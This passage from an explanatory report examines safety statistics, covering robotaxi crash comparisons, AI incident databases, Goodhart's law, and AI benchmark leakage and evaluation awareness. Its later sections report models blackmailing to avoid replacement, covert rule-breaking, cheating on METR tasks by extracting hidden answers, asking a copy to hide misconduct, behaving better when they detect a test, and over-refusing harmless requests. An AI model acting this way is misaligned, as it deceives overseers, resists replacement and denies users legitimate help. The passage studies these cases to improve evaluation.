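| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Safety features only | Autopilot's advantage |
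|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, as reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Early 2021, adjusted | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Late 2019, as reported | 32.6 | 47.6 | 32% |
| Late 2019, adjusted | 52.6 | 48.3 | −9% |
| Average of 11 quarters, as reported | | | 43% |
| Average of 11 quarters, adjusted | | | 10% |

After the adjustment, Autopilot did worse than ordinary driving in two of the 11 quarters. Goodall also estimated that correcting for the age of Tesla owners, who include few young drivers, would raise Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This correction affects both columns equally, so it matters only for a comparison with the general public, which Goodall didn't make because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

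The 10% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. If other roads were 2.3 times as dangerous as motorways, Autopilot's average advantage would vanish. Goodall's ratio covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, which he judged closest to Tesla's definition. But drivers in the study had 668 such crashes per 100 million miles, and only 27 in which an airbag went off. Tesla's rates of around 50 are much closer to the second figure. Airbag crashes in the study were slightly more frequent on motorways than on other roads (29 against 26), and with that ratio Autopilot's advantage would be about 47%. This doesn't validate Tesla's claim, because the study's roughly 34 million miles imply only about nine airbag crashes, far too few to establish a ratio. Nobody outside Tesla can determine Autopilot's advantage without the company's crash counts and mileage for each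 type of road.

### Worse on every road and better overall

The mix of roads can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an automated system and a group of human drivers each cover 100 million miles.

| | System: miles | System: crashes per million miles | Humans: miles | Humans: crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 90 million | 1.2 | 30 million | 1.0 |
| City streets | 10 million | 5.0 | 70 million | 4.0 |
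| All roads | 100 million | 1.58 | 100 million | 3.10 |

The system crashes 20% more often than humans on motorways and 25% more often on city streets. Yet its overall crash rate is about half theirs, because it does 90% of its driving on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the system drove the same mix of roads as humans, 30% motorways and 70% city streets, its overall rate would be 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 5.0 = 3.86, about 25% higher than theirs.

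Analysts shouldn't adjust for everything they can measure. Adjusting for road type is fair, because a motorway is safer whoever drives on it. But if a system has fewer crashes because it drives slowly, adjusting for speed would hide a real benefit.

### Tesla's newer method

Tesla now promotes FSD (Supervised), a more advanced system that still needs a driver to watch over it. The company estimates separate national averages for motorways and other roads, starting with government estimates of how many vehicles are in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It chose this category because it most resembles the crashes Tesla counts in its own cars, although a car can need towing without its airbags going off.

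The government figures have no suitable split by road type, so Tesla borrows one from its own manually driven cars. In effect,

US motorway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla motorway rate / manual Tesla overall rate)

If manually driven Teslas crash half as often as the average US car, for example, FSD's lead over the national average will be exactly twice its lead over manually driven Teslas, both on motorways and on other roads. The separate national averages therefore add no independent evidence about either type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower its estimate of the US average, and says the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct. That comparison removes differences between makes of car, but not the effect of drivers choosing when to switch the system on.

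Tesla's figures are also hard to compare over time. The company revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023). InsideEVs treats three successive falls in the Autopilot figure as a decline in safety, but the figure could also fall if people started using Autopilot on harder roads.

### Waymo's matched comparison

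Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so Waymo can't leave difficult stretches to a customer, although remote staff can advise the car. Waymo's Safety Impact Hub dashboard covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
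| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. The differences between these figures are too small to show that the cars are improving. The hub also lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time.

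The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo excludes motorways from both its own data and the human data, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so others can check the results. Its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. In one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

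US road-safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark, the human injury rate, to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. According to a footnote in the same post, 841 is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction, the figure would be about 510. Some correction is surely right, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

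Waymo also chooses which crashes to emphasize. In June 2025, it refocused the hub on the most severe outcomes, where the reductions tend to be largest, and it offers results for minor crashes only as a download (Waymo, 2025). There is good reason for this, since minor crashes are the hardest to compare with crashes by human drivers, and a few days later the federal government raised the amount of damage that makes a minor crash reportable, which interrupted the data series.

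### An outside check

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) filtered the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation off. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

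The study's counts show how much this judgement matters. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver during the study. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Definitely or possibly worth reporting to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
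| Definitely worth reporting | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The 83% figure is unfair to Waymo because it compares every scrape by a robotaxi with only the reported crashes by human drivers. Teoh and colleagues published the 68% figure, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Counting the doubtful cases against Waymo was the cautious choice.

The mix of cities hardly distorted the result, unlike the mix of roads. Los Angeles and Phoenix dominate the human drivers' total, while Waymo did over half of its driving in Phoenix alone, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's own mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%.

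San Francisco's figures are harder to interpret. The human injury rate there is 1.27 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, but 6.71 on Waymo's hub. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure includes Oakland and surrounding areas, while Waymo's concentrates on the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than humans by the first benchmark and has 90% fewer by the second. It does better than humans by either benchmark, but the number of injuries it has prevented depends greatly on which one is right.

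### What critics still dispute

Streetsblog (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a bar because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that the average driver represents the traffic its taxis join. It can also partly answer the complaint about newer cars with an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for recent models.

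Empty cars also complicate injury counts. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That's a strong reply, although empty taxis benefit the city only if they don't add to traffic.

The data also have gaps that better matching can't fill. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because it lacks hourly mileage for human drivers, and it doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. A crash count would also miss serious harm that a robotaxi can cause without hitting anything, such as by blocking an ambulance.

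Waymo is also the only company in the IIHS study with usable mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that without mileage, it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. Cruise, a former rival, had 41 driverless crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. A company with a low crash rate has more reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record may be better than the industry's.

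### Miles that don't match the crashes

The crash record of Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin looks better or worse depending on the baseline (Fortune, 2026). The cars had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. That is about four times the crash rate of human drivers if we use Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and more than eight times if we use a national figure of one crash every 500,000 miles.

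The second comparison probably mixes crashes with crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's hub, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles but one crashed vehicle every 304,000, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. By that standard, Tesla's robotaxis crashed about five times as often as human drivers. With only 14 crashes, the true multiple could be from about three to nine, and some of the 14 may have been too minor for a police report.

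Regulators can also rely on flawed mileage data. In January 2017 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that the rate of Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after the company added automatic steering. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim*, which used data obtained through a lawsuit, found problems in the mileage records and concluded that the claim was not well-founded.

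### Counting incidents without any miles

A crash count without mileage can easily mislead. According to Streetsblog (2022), Teslas accounted for 273, or 69.6%, of the crashes that US carmakers had reported with driver assistance in use. Tesla may also have had most of the cars using such systems, so this share doesn't show whether its cars crashed more often per mile.

A type of crash can account for a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes and still happen less often per mile. On Waymo's hub, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of the company's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of the human benchmark, but Waymo has roughly half as many of them per mile as humans do. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other crashes are even further below the human rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash without using mileage, so it makes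 no claim about rates.

AI in general has no agreed measure of use comparable to miles driven. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's incident monitor recorded 435 in its peak month, more than the database lists for all of 2025.

The two totals differ so much because their publishers collect incidents differently. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already listed. This keeps duplicates down, but the total depends on how many reports people send and how quickly editors review them. The OECD's monitor collects and sorts news articles automatically, so it can cover far more of them but may include marginal cases or count an event more than once. Adding the two totals would make no sense, and neither is an estimate of how much harm AI does.

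Both collections also depend on somebody writing about the harm. They over-represent countries with a large English-language press, and a famous chatbot's mistake is more likely to make the news than the same mistake by software used by a local welfare office. A person who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never realise that the advice was bad, so the harm may go unreported.

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of use × the rate of harm per use × the share of harms that get recorded. A 55% rise is too large to be chance, but it is compatible with very different trends in safety. The changes in use and recording below are invented.

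| Change in use of AI | Change in share of harms recorded | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| +30% | None | +20% |
| +30% | +40% | −15% |
| +100% | None | −22% |

Total harm can still grow while the rate falls, as in the last row, and a government planning help for victims should care about the total. But a newspaper that reports the 55% as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous is assuming that the first row describes what happened.

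### When outcomes are better evidence than tests

Crash data can show how often a system hurts people in ordinary use, which benchmark scores don't measure. Yu and colleagues estimated how often each kind of chatbot request arises, but crash data need no such estimate because they come from real traffic, where situations already occur in their real proportions. A single well-documented incident report can establish that a type of harm is possible, even if no one had thought to test for it and no one knows how much the system was used.

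Crash and incident counts still come from a selected sample, because companies decide where their systems operate. Waymo's current cities get little snow, so its record can't show how its cars would cope with a winter in Minneapolis. With a benchmark, testers can give every system the same hard question. Companies also write their own federal crash reports. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company failed to report the crash fully and later reached a settlement with NHTSA.

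Evidence from outcomes also arrives late, especially on the worst harms. According to a study that Goodall cites, 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that their rate of fatal crashes matches the national average. The software would have changed many times by then. Waymo's hub already pools every version since the service began, so an older version's record could hide a fault in the latest one. For a danger such as help with a biological weapon, outcome data would arrive only after an attack. Even for cars, Waymo uses separate tests and reviews to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then uses crash data to check that decision.

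## What happens when a safety score becomes a target?

Crash rates and benchmark scores are most informative when nobody is trying to improve the number for its own sake. Once customers, regulators or managers reward a good score, people try to raise it, and they can often do that faster than they can make anything safer. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, although its three best-known versions make slightly different claims.

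### A joke about money

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and studied how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Lending then soared, and within a couple of years his equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such equations failed in most developed countries at about that time, and that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, held up.

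Goodhart wrote his law as what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Part of the pattern could have appeared without any pressure on the measure. If a central bank picks the measure with the most stable record, some of that stability will have been luck, so the relationship will probably weaken afterwards. But Goodhart attributes much of the British failure to a real change in behaviour, as banks that were free to lend competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates.

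In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second half of this claim goes further than Goodhart did. A police force that must solve a certain share of crimes may stop recording the hard ones, which makes the statistic misleading, but it may also stop investigating them.

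The most familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the growing inspection of British universities. One of her examples is that a good degree distinguishes students less well once everyone is expected to get one.

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is easy to remember but too absolute. Campbell's law, that an indicator becomes more prone to corruption the more it is used to make decisions, is closer to how safety scores behave, since a score can become a fifth less useful when people optimize for it and still be worth reporting.

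### Four ways for a score and safety to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. The first, regressional Goodhart, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose a model's score M is its true safety G plus noise. True safety has an average of μ and a variance of V across models, and the noise has an average of zero and a variance of N. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the likeliest true value for a given score is the G that minimises

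(G − μ)² / V + (M − G)² / N

The first term grows when the true value is unusual, and the second grows when the noise is unusual. Setting the derivative to zero gives (G − μ) / V = (M − G) / N, and solving for G gives the same shrinkage formula that corrects the best score among several checkpoints:

expected G = μ + V / (V + N) × (M − μ)

With normal distributions, a model's most likely true safety value, given its score, is also its expected value. If true safety averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, then true safety accounts for 36 / 52, or 0.69, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 90 has an expected true value of 83.8. A buyer who wants an expected true value of 85 needs a score of about 91.7.

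For the checkpoints, the noise came from which prompts happened to be in the test, so a longer test would reduce it. When a safety score is a target, the noise also includes anything besides safety that raises the score, such as a polite style of refusal. Adding more prompts of the same kind will not remove that part of the noise.

In this example, the expected true value still rises with the score, so choosing the top-scoring model is sensible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the noise is distributed. Goodhart's law is weak when the noise is normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the best scores can correspond to worse results.

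Suppose, as a simplified case, that 1,000 models have the same spread of true safety as before and the test has no ordinary noise, but ten of the models have found a loophole that adds 25 points to their scores. Nearly every model that scores 85 does so without the loophole, and the true safety of models with that score averages about 84. A score of 95 without the loophole is so rare that nearly every model with that score used it, and the true safety of those models averages about 70. A buyer would therefore do better to choose a model that scores 85 than one that scores 95.

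In extremal Goodhart, pressure pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the underlying quality no longer holds. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher refusal rate on dangerous requests may well go with better judgement. But a developer can reach 100% with a model that refuses everything, which takes no judgement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the first kind, because the relationship can change sharply and nobody has yet seen data from the far end of the range.

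Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the score, or on one of its causes, without affecting the goal. Developers with large safety teams may publish longer system cards and also build safer models. A rule requiring longer cards would then lengthen the cards without making the models safer. Something similar can happen in language model training, which often uses a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A reward model may learn to favour length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

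In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits their knowledge of what the score rewards. The standard illustration is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In AI safety, the adversary could be the model itself or a developer who trains on the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this case out because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure deliberately, but warned that later models might be.

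### Seven places for China

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank designed the ranking to encourage reform (World Bank, 2020), and governments cared a great deal about their place. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data for two past editions. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they had happened. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

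China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that this ignored their reforms. In October 2017, the finished draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of similar countries had improved more. At the time, the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital.

According to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president asked the team to calculate China's ranking with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. The team next considered using only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

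A small group then looked for items in China's data that they could defend changing with the least damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. The group could defend the legal rights change by pointing to experts who disagreed about a Chinese law, so a reader who checked only that item might have found the change reasonable.

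Machen and colleagues found that the Doing Business team had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved. The World Bank was also selling advice to Saudi Arabia under a large set of contracts, and after an earlier disappointing result, staff had tried to work the Doing Business indicators into those contracts.

Georgieva headed the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out. In a statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings and interpretations about her own role. The investigators found no improper conduct by Chinese officials. The World Bank announced on 16 September that it was ending the report (World Bank, 2021).

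Here the publisher changed the numbers, though people usually worry that those under review will game a ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering a grade, which teaches the pupil nothing. An AI safety index publisher that depends on companies for money or access could face similar pressure. It would also have plenty of opportunity to alter the results, since many choices in an index are matters of judgement and a single point can move a company several places.

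### A refinery with a good injury rate

A score can also mislead when everyone reports it honestly. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

In 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on the site's low personal injury rate, which did not accurately measure process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The same year, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion about all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and noted that other companies had done the same.

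US employers calculate the injury rate as

recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A site with 2,000 full-time workers and 40 injuries a year has an injury rate of 2.0 per 100 workers. If better handrails and gloves cut the injuries to 20, the rate halves, which is a real benefit to the workers. But suppose that worn-out equipment meanwhile raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 3%. There will still be no explosion in 97 years out of 100, and in those years the injury rate will reflect only the improvement from the handrails and gloves.

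Managers with a target for injuries will sensibly focus on common accidents, since those make up nearly all of the count. AI developers could do the same, because fixing frequent, minor failures lowers the overall failure rate most, and dangerous failures may be too rare to affect the average. At Texas City, there was better evidence of danger than the injury count. The refinery had fatal accidents in 2004, and in a survey shortly before the explosion, workers told consultants that they feared a catastrophe.

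### Training that raises the score alone

A developer can raise a safety score in several ways without improving the property it is meant to measure, and different evidence exposes each one. The simplest is to train the model to refuse more requests. Suppose a developer retrains a model that judged requests fairly well, and this raises its score on a test of harmful requests. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the test doesn't measure how the model handles the other 99%.

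| Out of 10,000 real requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused (the score) | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 5% | 35% |
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 495 | 3,465 |

The score rises by 15 points, and the model answers 15 fewer harmful requests. But it also refuses 2,970 more harmless ones, about 198 for each harmful answer it avoids. That tradeoff may be justified if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but it is absurd if they are for rude jokes. In either case, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the ability most people would assume the score measures.

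The item response study of 134 models suggests that this tradeoff is common, but its correlations can't show whether developers were trying to raise their scores or being cautious.

Training can also improve a score more than it reduces harm when the two are only weakly linked. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. A developer might lower the score by removing swear words but leave the most hurtful insults, which contain none.

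### When the test is in the training data

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training can answer them well without having learned to behave well on other questions. This is called leakage, or contamination, and it often happens by accident. Yu and colleagues note that developers train on ever larger parts of the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available.

Leakage is much older than AI. In an American experiment around 1970, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach disadvantaged children and paid them for each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell noted that educators were still debating whether it was acceptable to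 practise on similar items from other tests.

As an ordinary part of safety work, AI developers train models on thousands of harmful requests written for that purpose. This comes close to cheating when the requests are reworded versions of a benchmark's prompts, but there is no sharp line between the two practices.

The best measurements of leakage come from ability tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a popular public set of problems, with their scores on about a thousand new problems written to match its style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. These results don't necessarily apply to safety tests, where a model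 needs to learn only a habit of refusing rather than an answer to each question. This could make leakage matter less, because the habit may carry over to new prompts, but it could also make leakage harder to detect.

### Models that recognise a test

Leakage concerns questions a model has seen before. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, even when the questions are new. It matters most for tests of behavior, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

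Researchers measure models' awareness of being tested in several ways, including asking them directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

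A second way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it says, unprompted, that it may be in one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The count is best read as a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore also suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases.

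Models can misbehave much less often when they conclude that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed models in an invented company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. When told to consider first whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that it was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

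These runs were grouped by whether the model became suspicious, so they were not a controlled comparison. Whatever made it suspicious in some runs may also have made it more careful. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research, provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of the test, more awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that awareness, though how much is unclear.

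A dashboard can't separate the two, because the rate it reports is a mixture:

measured rate = share of tests recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

With the two blackmail rates above, a model that recognises half of its tests would have a measured rate of 31%. If the next version recognised 80% of them and was otherwise identical, its measured rate would be 16%. The measured rate would fall by almost half, with no change in how the model acts when it thinks the situation is real.

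By 2026 the problem had begun to limit what outside evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no new serious misconduct in preliminary tests but often saw the model remark that it was being tested. Apollo decided it would learn little about the model's intentions either way without substantial further experiments. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment.

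Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. A model may treat a test as a puzzle with a score to maximise, and recognising the test could then make it behave worse than it would in real use.

### One model, three results

METR was measuring ability, and its result shows how much a score can depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from minutes to a day. METR then estimates the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a fault in the test environment or use a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden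 source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scores attempts that involve cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both use the same attempts by the model. The gap can be this wide because the estimate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks would be beyond it, at it or within it, depending on the rule.

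METR's usual rule is reasonable because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But the rule may give too low a figure, because some of those models could have done the task honestly. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it is less neutral than it seems. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

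METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A leaderboard would have had to pick one figure. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other rules would give a very different impression.

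None of the three figures measures safety. A model with a longer time horizon can do more, which may make it more dangerous, but the figure doesn't show what the model is inclined to do. The cheating is better evidence of that, though METR says how often a model cheats can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

METR found the result somewhat reassuring. Because the misbehaviour was open and OpenAI had reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer such tendencies, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A better score on a test of conduct could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

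### The case for targets

People who publish rankings reply that targets also make things better, and there is good evidence for this outside AI.

In the early 2000s the government in England set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment, published hospital ratings and threatened the jobs of managers who missed the targets. Scotland, which had a similar health service, did not. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared the two countries. The targets cut waiting times in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or that patients left in worse health.

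Gaming also occurred in the same health service at the same time. Ambulance crews had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and in some areas many recorded times were just below eight minutes and almost none were just above. Faster driving would have shortened times of every length, so the gap suggests that staff were altering records. This target therefore partly corrupted the data, although another target worked under the same government with similar penalties.

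Car makers have responded to crash tests in both ways. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test that strikes the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. The improvement for drivers was real, but most of the manufacturers had done much less to protect front passengers before the institute tested that side.

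The evidence for AI is much thinner. Some of the best comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The experts were free to try anything, so tuning to a fixed list of prompts can't explain the difference, and the safeguards had improved, at least on that model.

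But this doesn't show that public scores caused the improvement. Developers also worry about lawsuits, regulators and their own published risk thresholds. Testing the effect of the rankings would require a comparison like the one between England and Scotland, such as comparing risks that dashboards cover with similar risks that they omit. No such study seems to exist. Max Tegmark says his institute's survey influences discussions inside companies, which is plausible, but he runs the survey and so is not an independent source.

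### Telling gaming from improvement

The most direct check is to test the model on new prompts the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a model's score rises from 80% to 95% on public prompts, but only from 80% to 84% on private ones. About four of the 15 points reflect improvement that carries over to new prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the 11-point gap between the two final scores is about eight standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance. With 50 prompts in each set, it would be less than two standard errors.

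The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Evaluators can check this by testing a model trained before either set existed, which should score about the same on both.

Measures that carry no reward are also useful as checks. Goodhart could see that something had happened to broad money partly because narrow money had not changed in the same way. For AI, a rising refusal score is more convincing if the model still answers harmless requests as well as before. This check loses its value once developers optimise for the second measure too, but it is still harder to do well on both through a trick such as refusing everything.

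Neither check deals with evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test even if nobody outside has seen the questions. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or build them from records of actual use. They can also look at real outcomes, which crash records provide for robotaxis. If a model misbehaves in 1% of realistic tests but in 3% of a random sample of similar real work, the tests understate how often it misbehaves.

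Developers hold most such records for language models. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of its models and shared incidents it found with METR, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR concludes that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has become better behaved or only better at evading the monitoring. An outside evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

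## Which rules and practices reduce selective reporting?

Deep access for outside evaluators is one of several remedies for selective reporting, and each constrains a different choice.

| Choice | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests, runs and outcomes to report | Registering them in advance | Whether anyone compares the report with the plan |
| How to scale, weight and combine scores | Sensitivity analysis | Which alternatives count as reasonable |
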